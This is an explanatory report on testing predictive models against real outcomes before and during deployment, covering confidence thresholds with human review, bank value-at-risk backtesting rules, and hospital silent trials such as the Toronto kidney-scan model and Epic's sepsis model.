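A confidence threshold chosen on one set of cases can fail on another even when nothing has changed between them. Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the AI data company Scale AI, had 16 AI systems answer 750 questions about past hospital records and state their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They tested a policy that accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer.

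The researchers split the cases at random into two halves, chose a threshold for each system on the first half, and tested it on the second. They defined the reliability of the system and its reviewers together as

share accepted × accuracy on accepted answers + share reviewed × 0.9

The 0.9 is an assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time. Nobody reviewed the cases for this experiment.

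The target was a reliability of 0.76. One system, GLM-5.2, reached 0.762 on the second half while sending only 10.9% of the cases to reviewers. It still failed because its lower confidence bound was 0.725, below the target. The figures imply that it answered about 249 of 334 accepted cases correctly, and 334 cases are too few to rule out a true reliability below 0.76.

GLM-5.2 had done better on the first half. Chatrath and colleagues required each policy to reach at least 0.81 there, 5 points above the target. The later fall of nearly 5 points probably reflects luck and a threshold that happened to suit the first half. It can't be due to new patients or changes in treatment, since the two halves were random samples of the same cases. To qualify, the system would have needed a margin of at least 7.5 points, which would have raised the share of cases under review to 32%.

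Across the targets tested, 46% of policies qualified without a margin and 95% with the 5-point margin. A policy that only just reaches the target on the first half will often fall below it on the second. To qualify, its estimate must also exceed the target by enough that the lower bound, which was typically about 3 points below the estimate, still reaches the target. The margin makes qualifying more likely by sending more cases to reviewers, which takes more of their time.

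A pass could also be weak evidence that a system predicts well. Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified at the 0.76 target, but one of them, Gemini-3.1-Pro, did so only by sending every case to a reviewer. Reviewers were assumed to be right 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Luna would not have qualified if they were right less than 89% of the time.

Overall accuracy was a poor guide to how much review a system needed. On the first half, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of cases correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. But to qualify, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to reviewers and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

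### When the best forecaster is the wrong choice

Even a reliable comparison of forecasts may not identify the best model to deploy, because the most accurate model may not lead to the best decisions. *From Forecasting Leaderboards to Deployment Decisions* (Kim, 2026) examines cases where this happens. In one test on hourly traffic data, a system issues a fixed number of alerts and is penalised whenever it changes them. Without the penalty, the most accurate model also gave the best results. With the penalty, a model with smoother forecasts did better in all 100 runs, because the most accurate model reacted to every brief change.

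Kim proposes a set of checks before anyone claims that a leaderboard winner is the wrong model to deploy. The leaderboard winner must be the best model to deploy when changing a decision carries no penalty, and a different model must be best when it carries one. This difference must not depend on a near tie, must be statistically clear, and must recur in enough repetitions. The traffic example passed all these checks.

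Kim then applied the checks to 362 other combinations of data and decision rules. In 155 of them, the best forecaster and the best model for decisions appeared to differ, but none of the 155 passed every check. In 96, the two models already differed when changes cost nothing. In the rest, the difference depended on near ties (2), was not statistically clear (32) or did not recur often enough (25).

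The leaderboard winners may still have been unsafe to deploy despite this result. In the 96 cases, switching costs alone could not explain the difference, but a team might still have chosen the wrong model for its purpose. Some of the other cases may have failed because they had too little data. The traffic example also failed when Kim reduced it to 20 or fewer repetitions, although the effect was real.

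When evidence is missing, the protocol fails closed by withholding the claim that the model is the wrong choice, whereas a deployment gate fails closed by blocking the model. A team that treated the absence of such a claim as approval would admit models whenever the evidence was weak. The burden of proof therefore has to fit the decision. It makes sense to demand strong evidence before publishing a criticism of a leaderboard, but a hospital may need to act on a much weaker warning.

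### What replay cannot show

A replay uses recorded outcomes, so it can't show how a new model would change them. Dutta's experiment tested all four policies on the same sequence of prices, but a fund that traded heavily on the predictions could move prices. Attackers could likewise change their methods once a new intrusion detector began to block them. The hypothetical radiotherapy model would pass a replay, just as it would pass a shadow run.

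Chatrath and colleagues note that their method can test many thresholds on the same recorded answers because a reviewer sees an answer only after the AI system has finished. If a person could correct the system partway through, its later steps would change, and the researchers would have to rerun the system under each policy or simulate the result.

Replays also leave out people who overrule the gate. In these experiments, software applied each rule every time, so the results estimate how well a rule would work if everyone obeyed it. They can't show whether managers under pressure would wait another week or accept a rejection.

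The influence of the researchers' own choices is harder to rule out, because the outcomes already exist when they design the test. Dutta froze the rule before analysing the 48 weeks, but states that this is not the same as independent preregistration. He had also used the last 26 weeks in an earlier study of model maintenance, though he had not yet seen how the gate performed on them. Guo had explored related versions of the energy data before the final test. The intrusion researchers fixed the plan for each main stage before running it, but designed later stages after seeing earlier results.

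Recorded data can also contain hidden faults. In the three datasets used in the intrusion study, between 11% and 36% of rows repeated an earlier row, so a model could be tested on examples it had been trained on. When the researchers kept all copies of a row in the same split and reran the experiment, the benefit of more training data on ToN-IoT fell from 1.00 to 0.38 points. The new run also used different random seeds, so the duplicates may not explain the whole drop.

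Outside review might catch some of these problems, but the papers show little sign of it so far. Dutta, Guo and Kim are each the sole author of their papers, and none of the five papers names a journal or conference that has accepted it. The intrusion study is a manuscript whose dates of receipt and acceptance are still blank. Dutta leaves a live deployment, with costs and weights fixed in advance, to future work.

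## Bank rules that withdraw approval from failing risk models

Bank supervisors have applied an outcome gate to models in daily use since the 1990s. People can overrule this gate, unlike the gates in replay experiments. Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies must hold capital, which is money from shareholders that can absorb losses. With a supervisor's approval, a bank may use its own model to calculate how much capital its trading requires. If its losses exceed the model's forecasts too often, the bank must hold more capital and can eventually lose the approval.

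Most of these models are statistical rather than machine-learned. One common type, historical simulation, estimates possible losses from the past year's daily market movements. Another, GARCH, gives more weight to recent movements, so it reacts faster when markets become volatile. The rules apply the same test to both types because the test compares only forecasts and outcomes.

### Value at risk and exceptions

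The forecast is called value at risk, or VaR. If a bank's 99% one-day VaR is $10 million, the model predicts a loss of more than $10 million on only one trading day in 100. A day when the loss exceeds the VaR is called an exception. Each forecast can be checked after a day, but the whole bank produces only one outcome per day, so a year of trading gives about 250 cases.

Traders can change a day's result by buying and selling, so banks also calculate a hypothetical profit or loss, which is what they would have made or lost by keeping the previous evening's holdings. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a standard from the international body of central banks and supervisors, requires banks to count exceptions separately for hypothetical and actual results and to use the larger count. If a bank can't calculate either result or its VaR for a day, that day counts as an exception.

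The number of exceptions in the last 250 trading days determines a multiplier, which applies to the main part of the capital that the model calculates:

| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier | Increase over green |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | none |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 13% |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 | 17% |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 | 22% |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 | 25% |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 | 28% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 33% |

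The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains the size of these increases. With five exceptions in 250 days, VaR appears to cover losses on 98% of days instead of 99%. If daily results follow a bell curve, the loss at the 99th percentile is 1.13 times the loss at the 98th, and 1.5 × 1.13 is 1.70. The same calculation for ten exceptions gives 1.99. The penalty works much like recalibration because it raises the bank's capital to roughly what an accurate model would have required. Extreme losses are more common in real markets than under a bell curve, which calls for a larger correction. The Committee took this into account when it chose the multipliers, but they hardly differ from the bell-curve figures.

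### How often the zones are wrong

A correct 99% model expects 2.5 exceptions in 250 days. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding the results for k from 0 to 4 gives 89.2%, so a correct model has five or more exceptions in 10.8% of years. A model with a true coverage of 97% expects 7.5 exceptions. Replacing 0.01 with 0.03 and 0.99 with 0.97 shows that it has four or fewer 12.8% of the time. It then stays in the green zone even though losses exceed its forecasts three times as often as promised.

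| True coverage | Expected exceptions | Green | Amber | Red |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

With so few cases, any single limit would often block correct models or pass faulty ones, so the Committee chose three zones. A correct model almost never reaches the red zone, but over ten separate years it has a 68% chance of entering the amber zone at least once. Such mistakes are tolerable because the amber zone carries only a small penalty, but they would not be if banks lost approval at five exceptions, where that zone begins.

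The count also doesn't reflect the size of each loss. With a VaR of $10 million, a loss of $10.1 million and a loss of $100 million each count as one exception.

### What is automatic and what supervisors decide

The rule gives supervisors more discretion than the table shows. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically or may withdraw approval. In the amber zone, the supervisor must require more capital, but the table is only a guide to how much. The bank must document and explain each exception, and it can present evidence about the causes. The supervisor may also withdraw approval from an amber-zone model that has severe basic faults.

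According to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, banks in the United States apply the multiplier themselves unless their regulator tells them in writing to do something else. The penalty therefore takes effect by default.

The gate also applies before a model enters service. To get approval, a bank must submit a year of backtesting results.

### Separate tests for trading desks

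A bank-wide total can hide a bad model, because one desk's gains may offset another's losses. The Basel standard therefore sets separate limits for each trading desk. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, in 12 months, the bank must calculate capital for all of that desk's positions with the standardised approach, a formula set by regulators. Because this fallback is already in place, the desk can keep trading after its model fails.

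These limits are lenient. A correct model averages 2.5 exceptions a year at the 99% level and 6.25 at the 97.5% level. If days are independent, it would exceed the limit of 12 about once in 500,000 years. A model whose true coverage is 95% has five times as many exceptions as it should at the 99% level, yet it would stay within that limit 52% of the time. But a much stricter limit would wrongly block many desks at a large bank. If approval were withdrawn at five exceptions, about five of every 50 desks with correct models would lose it each year.

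Backtesting may not reveal that a model leaves out a risk if that risk has not yet caused a large loss. The profit-and-loss attribution test can find such omissions earlier. For each of the last 250 days, it takes a desk's hypothetical profit or loss, calculated with the prices traders use, and compares it to the result that the risk model calculates from the same holdings and that day's market movements. Neither figure is a forecast, and an unexpected market movement should affect both, so a difference between them suggests that the risk model leaves out something that affects prices or values the holdings too crudely.

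The first measure in the test is the Spearman correlation, which shows how similarly the two sets of results rank the days. The second is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference between the two sets in the share of days at or below any given profit or loss. A difference of 0.12 corresponds to 30 days out of 250.

| Zone | Spearman correlation | | Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | Consequence |
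|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Green | above 0.80 | and | below 0.09 | no surcharge |
| Amber | any other result | | any other result | capital surcharge |
| Red | below 0.70 | or | above 0.12 | standardised approach |

The test needs both measures. Suppose a risk model reports every gain and loss at half its true size. It ranks the days perfectly, so its correlation is 1, but if the results follow a bell curve, its Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is about 0.16, which puts the desk in the red zone. If the model produced the right set of results on the wrong days, the statistic would be zero, which is a perfect score, but the correlation would be close to zero, which is a poor one.

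A desk that loses approval through this test can regain it only after its attribution results return to the green zone and its exceptions have stayed within the limits for 12 months. The whole bank can also lose eligibility if the desks that pass the tests account for less than 10% of its capital requirement for market risk.

### The record before 2020

The bank-wide rule had one weakness in calm markets and another in the crisis of 2007 to 2009. In *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) found that VaR at several large American banks was too high both before and after the crisis. The rule does not penalise this, although a model that regularly overstates risk is also poorly calibrated and leads the bank to hold more capital than it needs.

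During the crisis, the same banks had far too many exceptions, often in clusters. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (2014), an earlier version of the study, compared the banks' forecasts with those from GARCH models estimated directly from their trading revenues. These had fewer exceptions and no clusters. Since a fairly simple method did better, the market turmoil can't fully explain the banks' results.

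A working paper from the consultancy McKinsey reports that many banks had more than 30 exceptions over 2007 and 2008, when three to five would have been normal. Such a bank would have had more than 15 in at least one of the two years, well into the red zone. The figure is rough, but it agrees with the finding that exceptions were excessive.

Backtesting detected the failure only after the banks had lost the money. If a model's true exception rate suddenly rises from 1% to 5%, it takes 100 trading days on average to produce five new exceptions. A bank in the United States then keeps its old multiplier until the next quarterly update. Regulators responded to the crisis with new capital rules, known as Basel 2.5, which added a second VaR based on a period of severe market stress so that banks would hold more capital before the next shock.

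### The relief of March 2020

*Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) used confidential data from 25 American banks to examine the shock of the coronavirus pandemic. The nine most important banks had 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each. A correct model would have produced about 0.6 per bank over those 62 trading days. Hypothetical losses on the days with exceptions totalled $6.3 billion, with trading in credit and interest rates contributing the most.

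American regulators first let banks keep their end-2019 multipliers until 30 September 2020, which reduced required capital for market risk by about $3.3 billion, or 9%. After collecting more information from the banks, regulators excluded every exception between 6 and 27 March from the count. They still counted exceptions outside those dates, which they traced mostly to month-end valuation changes or risks specific to one bank.

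The ECB, the euro area's central bank, kept counting the exceptions. In April 2020, it temporarily lowered a separate multiplier, set by supervisors, to offset the rise in the multiplier based on backtesting. It promised to review the change after six months. According to Wilkes (2020), in *FRTB Special report 2020*, EU governments agreed temporary changes to the law, while the ECB's head of supervision wanted legislators to trust supervisors' judgement.

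Abboud and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve, give two main reasons for the American relief. First, they attribute the exceptions to extraordinary markets more than to bad models. The VIX, a measure of expected share-price volatility, rose by as much as 24.9 points in a day that quarter, 3.6 times the 99th-percentile daily rise of 2007 to 2009. They also tested six benchmark models on an equal mix of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The banks averaged 6.3 exceptions in the quarter, close to the best benchmark model's six, while the worst had 11.

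The other reason is that a higher multiplier could have made the crisis worse. Banks that need more capital just after losing money may lend less or stop buying assets that others want to sell. O'Brien and Berkowitz, in *Estimating Bank Trading Risk*, describe a related argument that institutions using VaR all try to sell when volatility rises, which pushes prices down further. Lazar and Zhang, in *Market Risk Measurement*, also think that so many exceptions lead to inflated capital requirements. The largest banks could also absorb their hypothetical losses at the time, because profits on new trades more than offset them.

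### Whether the relief defeated the gate

The benchmark comparison supports the relief less than it seems to, because it is a paired comparison and the gate applies an absolute rule. The results show that the banks' models were about as good as the alternatives, but not that they achieved 99% coverage. If days are independent, a correct model would have six or more exceptions in such a quarter only about once in 26,000 quarters, so the best benchmark failed too.

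Part of the failure also looks avoidable. A GARCH model with daily updates to its settings had six exceptions, while the same model with settings fixed in 2019 had nine. Abboud and colleagues cite separate work showing that forecasts for individual trading desks were slow to reflect new information during the crash. They also acknowledge that the banks' habit of overstating VaR may have reduced their exceptions in March, so a bank with only six exceptions could still have had a model that adapted badly to the shock.

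Profits from new trades help to show that the banks were solvent, but they are not evidence that the forecasts were right. The test uses hypothetical results to exclude those trades.

Even so, delaying the penalty was probably sensible. The delay left the models in use and affected only the extra capital banks had to hold. Suddenly demanding capital from many banks at once could have hurt borrowers and markets, so penalising models wrongly risked unusually serious harm. The delay also had an end date and gave regulators time to investigate.

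Excluding every exception in a three-week period is harder to defend. The dates applied to all banks, so the exclusion also removed exceptions that faulty models caused during the crash. If banks expect similar relief in every crisis, the penalty will mainly affect a bank whose model fails when others do not. Banks would still have a reason to avoid having a worse model than their competitors, but much less reason to prepare for a shock that all the models underestimate.

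The Basel standard has a better compromise for trading desks. In a severe crisis that affects many banks, a supervisor may let desks keep using their models, provided the models reflect the new market conditions as quickly as practicable. This would avoid the immediate penalty without treating the forecasts as adequate. Abboud and colleagues mention no such condition in the American relief.

The newer Basel rules base the main capital calculation on stressed conditions alone, so capital requirements should rise less when markets become volatile. This should also reduce the pressure to grant relief. But backtesting exceptions can still raise the multiplier, and Abboud and colleagues expect supervisors to need some flexibility.

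The 2020 episode is evidence only about a financial penalty, because Abboud and colleagues report no case in which a bank lost permission to use its model. We also can't tell from it how banks would have built their models without the rule that withdraws approval from failing ones.

### The wider American guidance

Banks also use models to predict loan defaults and detect fraud, and most of these models have no table of exceptions and penalties. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, covered bank models in general. It said banks should compare predictions with actual outcomes, which it called outcomes analysis, and should adjust, recalibrate or redevelop a model whose results consistently fell outside limits set in advance.

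In the full text of their joint guidance, the OCC (2011) and the Federal Reserve came close to making deployment conditional on outcomes. They advised banks to test an adjusted model and the original against the same realised outcomes. If the adjusted model did no better, it probably needed more changes before it replaced the original. Banks were to reject a model whose faults were too severe to fix. The agencies also warned that good results on held-out data could not replace backtesting, and that a high rate of overrides often meant the model needed revision.

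On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it keeps outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. A good plan may include procedures for responding to problems before and after approval.

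SR 26-2 leaves more to each bank than SR 11-7 did. Under SR 11-7, changes to a model were "warranted" if its results were consistently outside the bank's limits, whereas under SR 26-2 they "may be warranted". The section on outcomes analysis no longer includes the comparison between an adjusted model and the original. Banks generally validate a model before first use, but an urgent business need can justify using it before validation, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. Regulators will not criticise a bank simply for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. The capital rules for trading are separate and remain binding.

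SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other machine-learned models, so outcomes analysis applies to a model that predicts loan defaults but not to an AI agent that processes loan applications. Banks set the controls for excluded systems through their own risk management. The same day, the regulators announced in an OCC bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that they would soon ask for information about how banks use AI, including these systems.

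## Silent trials in hospitals

Regulators require banks to compare their trading models' forecasts with outcomes, but hospitals mostly decide for themselves whether to test a predictive model on their own patients before using it. A silent trial, the medical name for a shadow run, lets them do this at little risk. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) places it between developing a model and running a clinical study in which staff can see its predictions.

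### How a silent trial runs

Before the trial, the team freezes the model, defines the outcome and sets the threshold above which a prediction would trigger a warning. Engineers then connect the model to the hospital's live records. The model must make each prediction when a clinician would need it, using only the data staff have entered by then.

In a silent trial, the software stores its predictions where the clinical team can't see them, and doctors and nurses treat patients as usual. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. In the first half of 2024, a model predicted the child's length of stay at each of 1,052 admissions to the heart services. The researchers then compared the predictions with the actual stays.

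A hospital records a child's length of stay when the child goes home, but other outcomes take more work to establish. To check whether a model read a scan correctly, the hospital may need a specialist to review the scan, and the specialist should not know what the model predicted.

Once the outcomes are known, the team compares them with the predictions. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends measuring how well the model ranks patients, its calibration, its performance in subgroups and how many alerts staff would have received. A model that ranks patients well can still produce more alerts than a ward can handle. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* adds that a silent trial tests whether the model's inputs arrive reliably in live use.

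The hospital then has three options. If the results are good enough, it can proceed to a study in which clinicians see the predictions and researchers measure whether patients benefit. If the model has a fault that engineers can fix, they fix it and run the model silently again on new patients, because the first group's outcomes guided the fix. Otherwise, the hospital stops. As with any outcome gate, the team should write down in advance which results would lead to each decision.

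### Kidney scans in Toronto

Kwong and colleagues ran their silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Their model was for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of one or both kidneys caused by poor drainage of urine. Some need surgery, while in others the swelling goes away by itself. To tell them apart, doctors usually repeat an ultrasound every three to six months for several years. They may also order a test that exposes the child to radiation and requires a needle in a vein and a urinary catheter. The researchers hoped a model could predict from early ultrasound images which kidneys would need surgery, and so spare some children the other tests.

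The dataset contained 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children, and a kidney counted as obstructed if the child eventually had an operation to relieve the blockage. On a random fifth of these scans, the model had an AUROC of 0.90. The clinicians wanted a threshold that would catch about 90% of obstructed kidneys, because missing one could do serious harm. At that threshold, the model caught 92% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly identified 69% of the unobstructed ones.

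From August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded the model's predictions for new patients and hid them from the clinicians. This first silent run covered 523 scans from 150 children. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than a random ranking, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. The AUROC's 95% interval had zero width, which suggests the model gave practically every scan the same score.

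Doctors and engineers discussed what might have changed and found three differences. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks compared with 61 in the original data. Of the obstructed kidneys, 42% were on the right side, compared with 36% before. The original images were also JPEG files, a format that compresses an image by discarding some detail, while the new ones were PNG files, which keep all of it. The researchers then tried to correct for each difference:

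| Model | Tested on | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys caught | Other kidneys cleared |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | Held-out original scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent run | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| With age and side added | First silent run | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| With images saved as JPEG | First silent run | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| With both changes | First silent run | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
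| With both changes, retrained | Second silent run | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

Kwong and colleagues attribute the recovery to correcting all three differences, but in their results almost all of it came from the image format. Saving the new images as JPEG files raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.84, and adding the child's age and the side of the kidney raised it by only another 0.01. In the second silent run, a version without age and side did slightly better, at 0.92. The main fault was therefore a mismatch between the test and live pipelines, and the change in patients mattered little.

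The researchers could have noticed this fault without outcomes, just by running the model on live images, because a model that flags every kidney is obviously broken. But they needed outcomes to find out whether the repair had worked.

The 0.85 is weak evidence of that because it comes from the same scans the researchers used to find the repair. The second silent run is better evidence because it tested the model on 711 new scans from 202 children, after the researchers had retrained it on the original scans and those from the first run. The model caught about 73 of the 75 obstructed kidneys, but it also flagged about 293 of the 636 others, so only about one in five flagged kidneys was obstructed. A doctor could not send a child for surgery based on such a warning. The model might still help doctors decide which children can safely have fewer tests, because it cleared more than half of the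 unobstructed kidneys and missed very few obstructed ones.

Kwong and colleagues report that the model caught more than 90% of obstructed kidneys in every group they checked, including all of those in girls, but the second run contained only six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls. Even if those scans were independent, six out of six would be compatible with a true rate as low as 61%. The outcomes may also be incomplete, because doctors follow these children for several years and the paper appeared two years after the first run began. Some kidneys that the researchers counted as unobstructed may have needed surgery later.

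The trial also covered matters that an accuracy score can't measure. Staff with no training on the application could get a prediction in under a minute. A questionnaire for families showed that many did not understand how the model would be used in their child's care, and the researchers took this into account when designing the final version.

People made every decision in this trial. The clinicians agreed on the 90% target before testing, but they used it to set the threshold for a warning. The methods section gives no AUROC at which the model would pass and no point at which the team would give up. The researchers judged the first result unacceptable, chose the repairs, and decided when the model was working well enough to continue. The trial worked, because their decisions kept a useless model away from patients before any harm occurred. But the failure was so extreme that almost any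 fixed rule would also have blocked the model. The case can't show whether the team or a rule would have caught a fall from 0.90 to 0.80.

### Chest X-rays in Greater Manchester

A hospital can also use a silent run to choose a system's settings. NHS hospitals in England take more than eight million chest X-rays a year, and only about 1.4% of those requested by family doctors belong to patients with lung cancer. Software that spots suspicious X-rays can move them to the front of the queue for a radiologist. The hospital has to decide which findings count as suspicious. Some patients with cancer will wait longer if it chooses too few, but if it chooses too many, so many X-rays become urgent that the queue hardly changes.

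Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, studied this choice at seven NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. The software, made by Annalise.ai, can detect up to 124 findings. In June and July 2024, it analysed 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors, and nobody treating the patients could see its results.

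Two months is too short to learn which of these patients had lung cancer, so the researchers also ran the software on older X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer, identified through a regional cancer registry. They compared how often each finding appeared in the two groups. A finding that is much more common among patients with cancer is a good reason to read an X-ray sooner.

The supplier and senior clinicians had already agreed on a list of 41 findings that might deserve priority. The researchers compared the full list with two shorter ones:

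| Findings that give an X-ray priority | Known cancers flagged | New X-rays flagged | Estimated X-rays read per cancer found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% | 39 |
| The 18 that were over five times as common in the cancer group | 90.8% | 10.8% | 12 |
| 32 chosen by clinicians | 95.9% | 21.6% | 23 |

A group of radiologists, radiographers and lung doctors chose the 32 findings after seeing how common each one was. Their choice reduced the number of urgent X-rays over the two months from 5,234 under the original list to 2,987, but the software missed 18 more of the 1,282 known cancers. The trusts made this change before any clinician used the system, and used the results to prepare its safety documents.

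The share of new X-rays that the software flagged directly measures the workload to expect. The estimates of how well it found cancer among those patients are much less secure, because Bramley and colleagues did not follow them up. They assumed that 1% of the patients (138 people) had a cancer visible on the X-ray, and that the software would flag the same proportion of these as in the older group. They report that 99.95% of the patients whose X-rays were not flagged would be free of visible lung cancer, but under the same 1% assumption, the figure would be 99% even if the software flagged nobody.

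The older group also excludes lung cancer patients whose X-rays had shown nothing suspicious to the radiologist at the time, and up to a fifth of lung cancers don't show up on an X-ray. The 95.9% therefore doesn't show what share of all lung cancers the software would flag, or whether it would detect ones that radiologists miss. Checking the 13,802 patients against the cancer registry a year or so later would replace the assumed cancer rate with real outcomes.

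The Manchester study was a shadow run but not an outcome gate. It gave the trusts good reasons to prefer one setting over another, but its methods did not specify any result that would have led them to reject the software. The paper's author affiliations include Annalise.ai and Sectra, whose platform ran the software.

### A sepsis model that hospitals used before testing it

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic, which makes hospital record software, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model before independent researchers had published a large test of it.

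*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the Epic sepsis model's predictions with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved the development of sepsis. The stays dated from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), so this was a study of past records, not a silent trial. The model's AUROC was 0.63, substantially below what Epic had reported.

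This figure means that a patient who developed sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a patient who did not. Some press coverage misunderstood it. MedCity News (2021) wrote that the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time. The share of correct classifications would be a poor measure here anyway, because a model that never gave a warning would be correct for 93% of the stays.

The model raised alerts for nearly a fifth of hospitalised patients, yet it missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* puts the share of correct alerts at 12%, or about seven false alarms for every patient correctly flagged. Andrew Wong, the study's first author, told MedCity News that the model had only minimal benefit beyond usual clinical practice.

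Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The model might therefore have passed a deployment gate that used billing codes to define the outcome.

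The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so the model could score well by detecting that suspicion. A silent trial would expose this weakness only if the team checked whether the warnings came before doctors acted.

The University of Michigan deactivated the model in 2020, before the study appeared. It seems to have done so because of a surge in alerts early in the pandemic, like the one Davis, Dorn and colleagues describe, and not because it had compared predictions with outcomes. The hospital already had the outcomes it needed to detect the model's poor accuracy, since the stays in the study had ended the previous autumn.

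The deactivation was also temporary. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers four American health systems, including Michigan, that had moved to a revised version of Epic's model. All four had used the original for live alerts until they switched, and the data on Michigan's revised version begin in November 2024. Michigan must therefore have resumed using a model that its own researchers had found to perform poorly.

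### Epic's revised model

Epic released the revised version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version is trained on each hospital's own patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. These changes address two likely causes of the original's failure. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs for the original ranging from 0.47 to 0.83 across hospitals.

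This time, independent results broadly supported the developer's figures. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues examined 227,091 hospital visits and found AUROCs from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. On the same patients, the original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

A hospital would be unwise to rely on another hospital's results. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100, while Emory in Atlanta could use 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. The proportion of flagged patients who developed sepsis also varied, from 13% to 26%. At Michigan, the researchers had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival, before the hospital had the blood count that the model needs.

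The study reversed the usual roles in a silent trial. The new model was already sending alerts to staff, while the old one ran silently for comparison. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to run both models silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. They could have avoided this problem by hiding only the new model's predictions and keeping the old alerts in place until the results were available.

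The live alerts may also have made the new model look better than it was. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a laboratory culture and given antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do both. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the new model arrived, which makes a large effect less likely.

Epic's customers have been slow to replace the original model, despite the Michigan study's evidence that it performed poorly. In August 2025, four years after that study, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the revised model, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

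### How common local checks are

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed responses from 2,425 American hospitals to a 2023 national survey. According to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works, 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% reported evaluating their models' accuracy locally, and 44% reported checking them locally for bias.

According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, the share of hospitals that evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024. In 2024, 58.1% also monitored models after introducing them.

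Local checks matter more because many hospitals don't build their own models. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that in 2025, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from the company that supplies their record software. That company may have tested its model thoroughly elsewhere, but not on the hospital's own patients.

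The survey in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* asked hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated for accuracy and bias on their own data, and what share they had monitored after introduction. A hospital that ran a six-month silent trial could give the same answer as one that looked at a few old records. The answers also don't show what happened to models that did badly.

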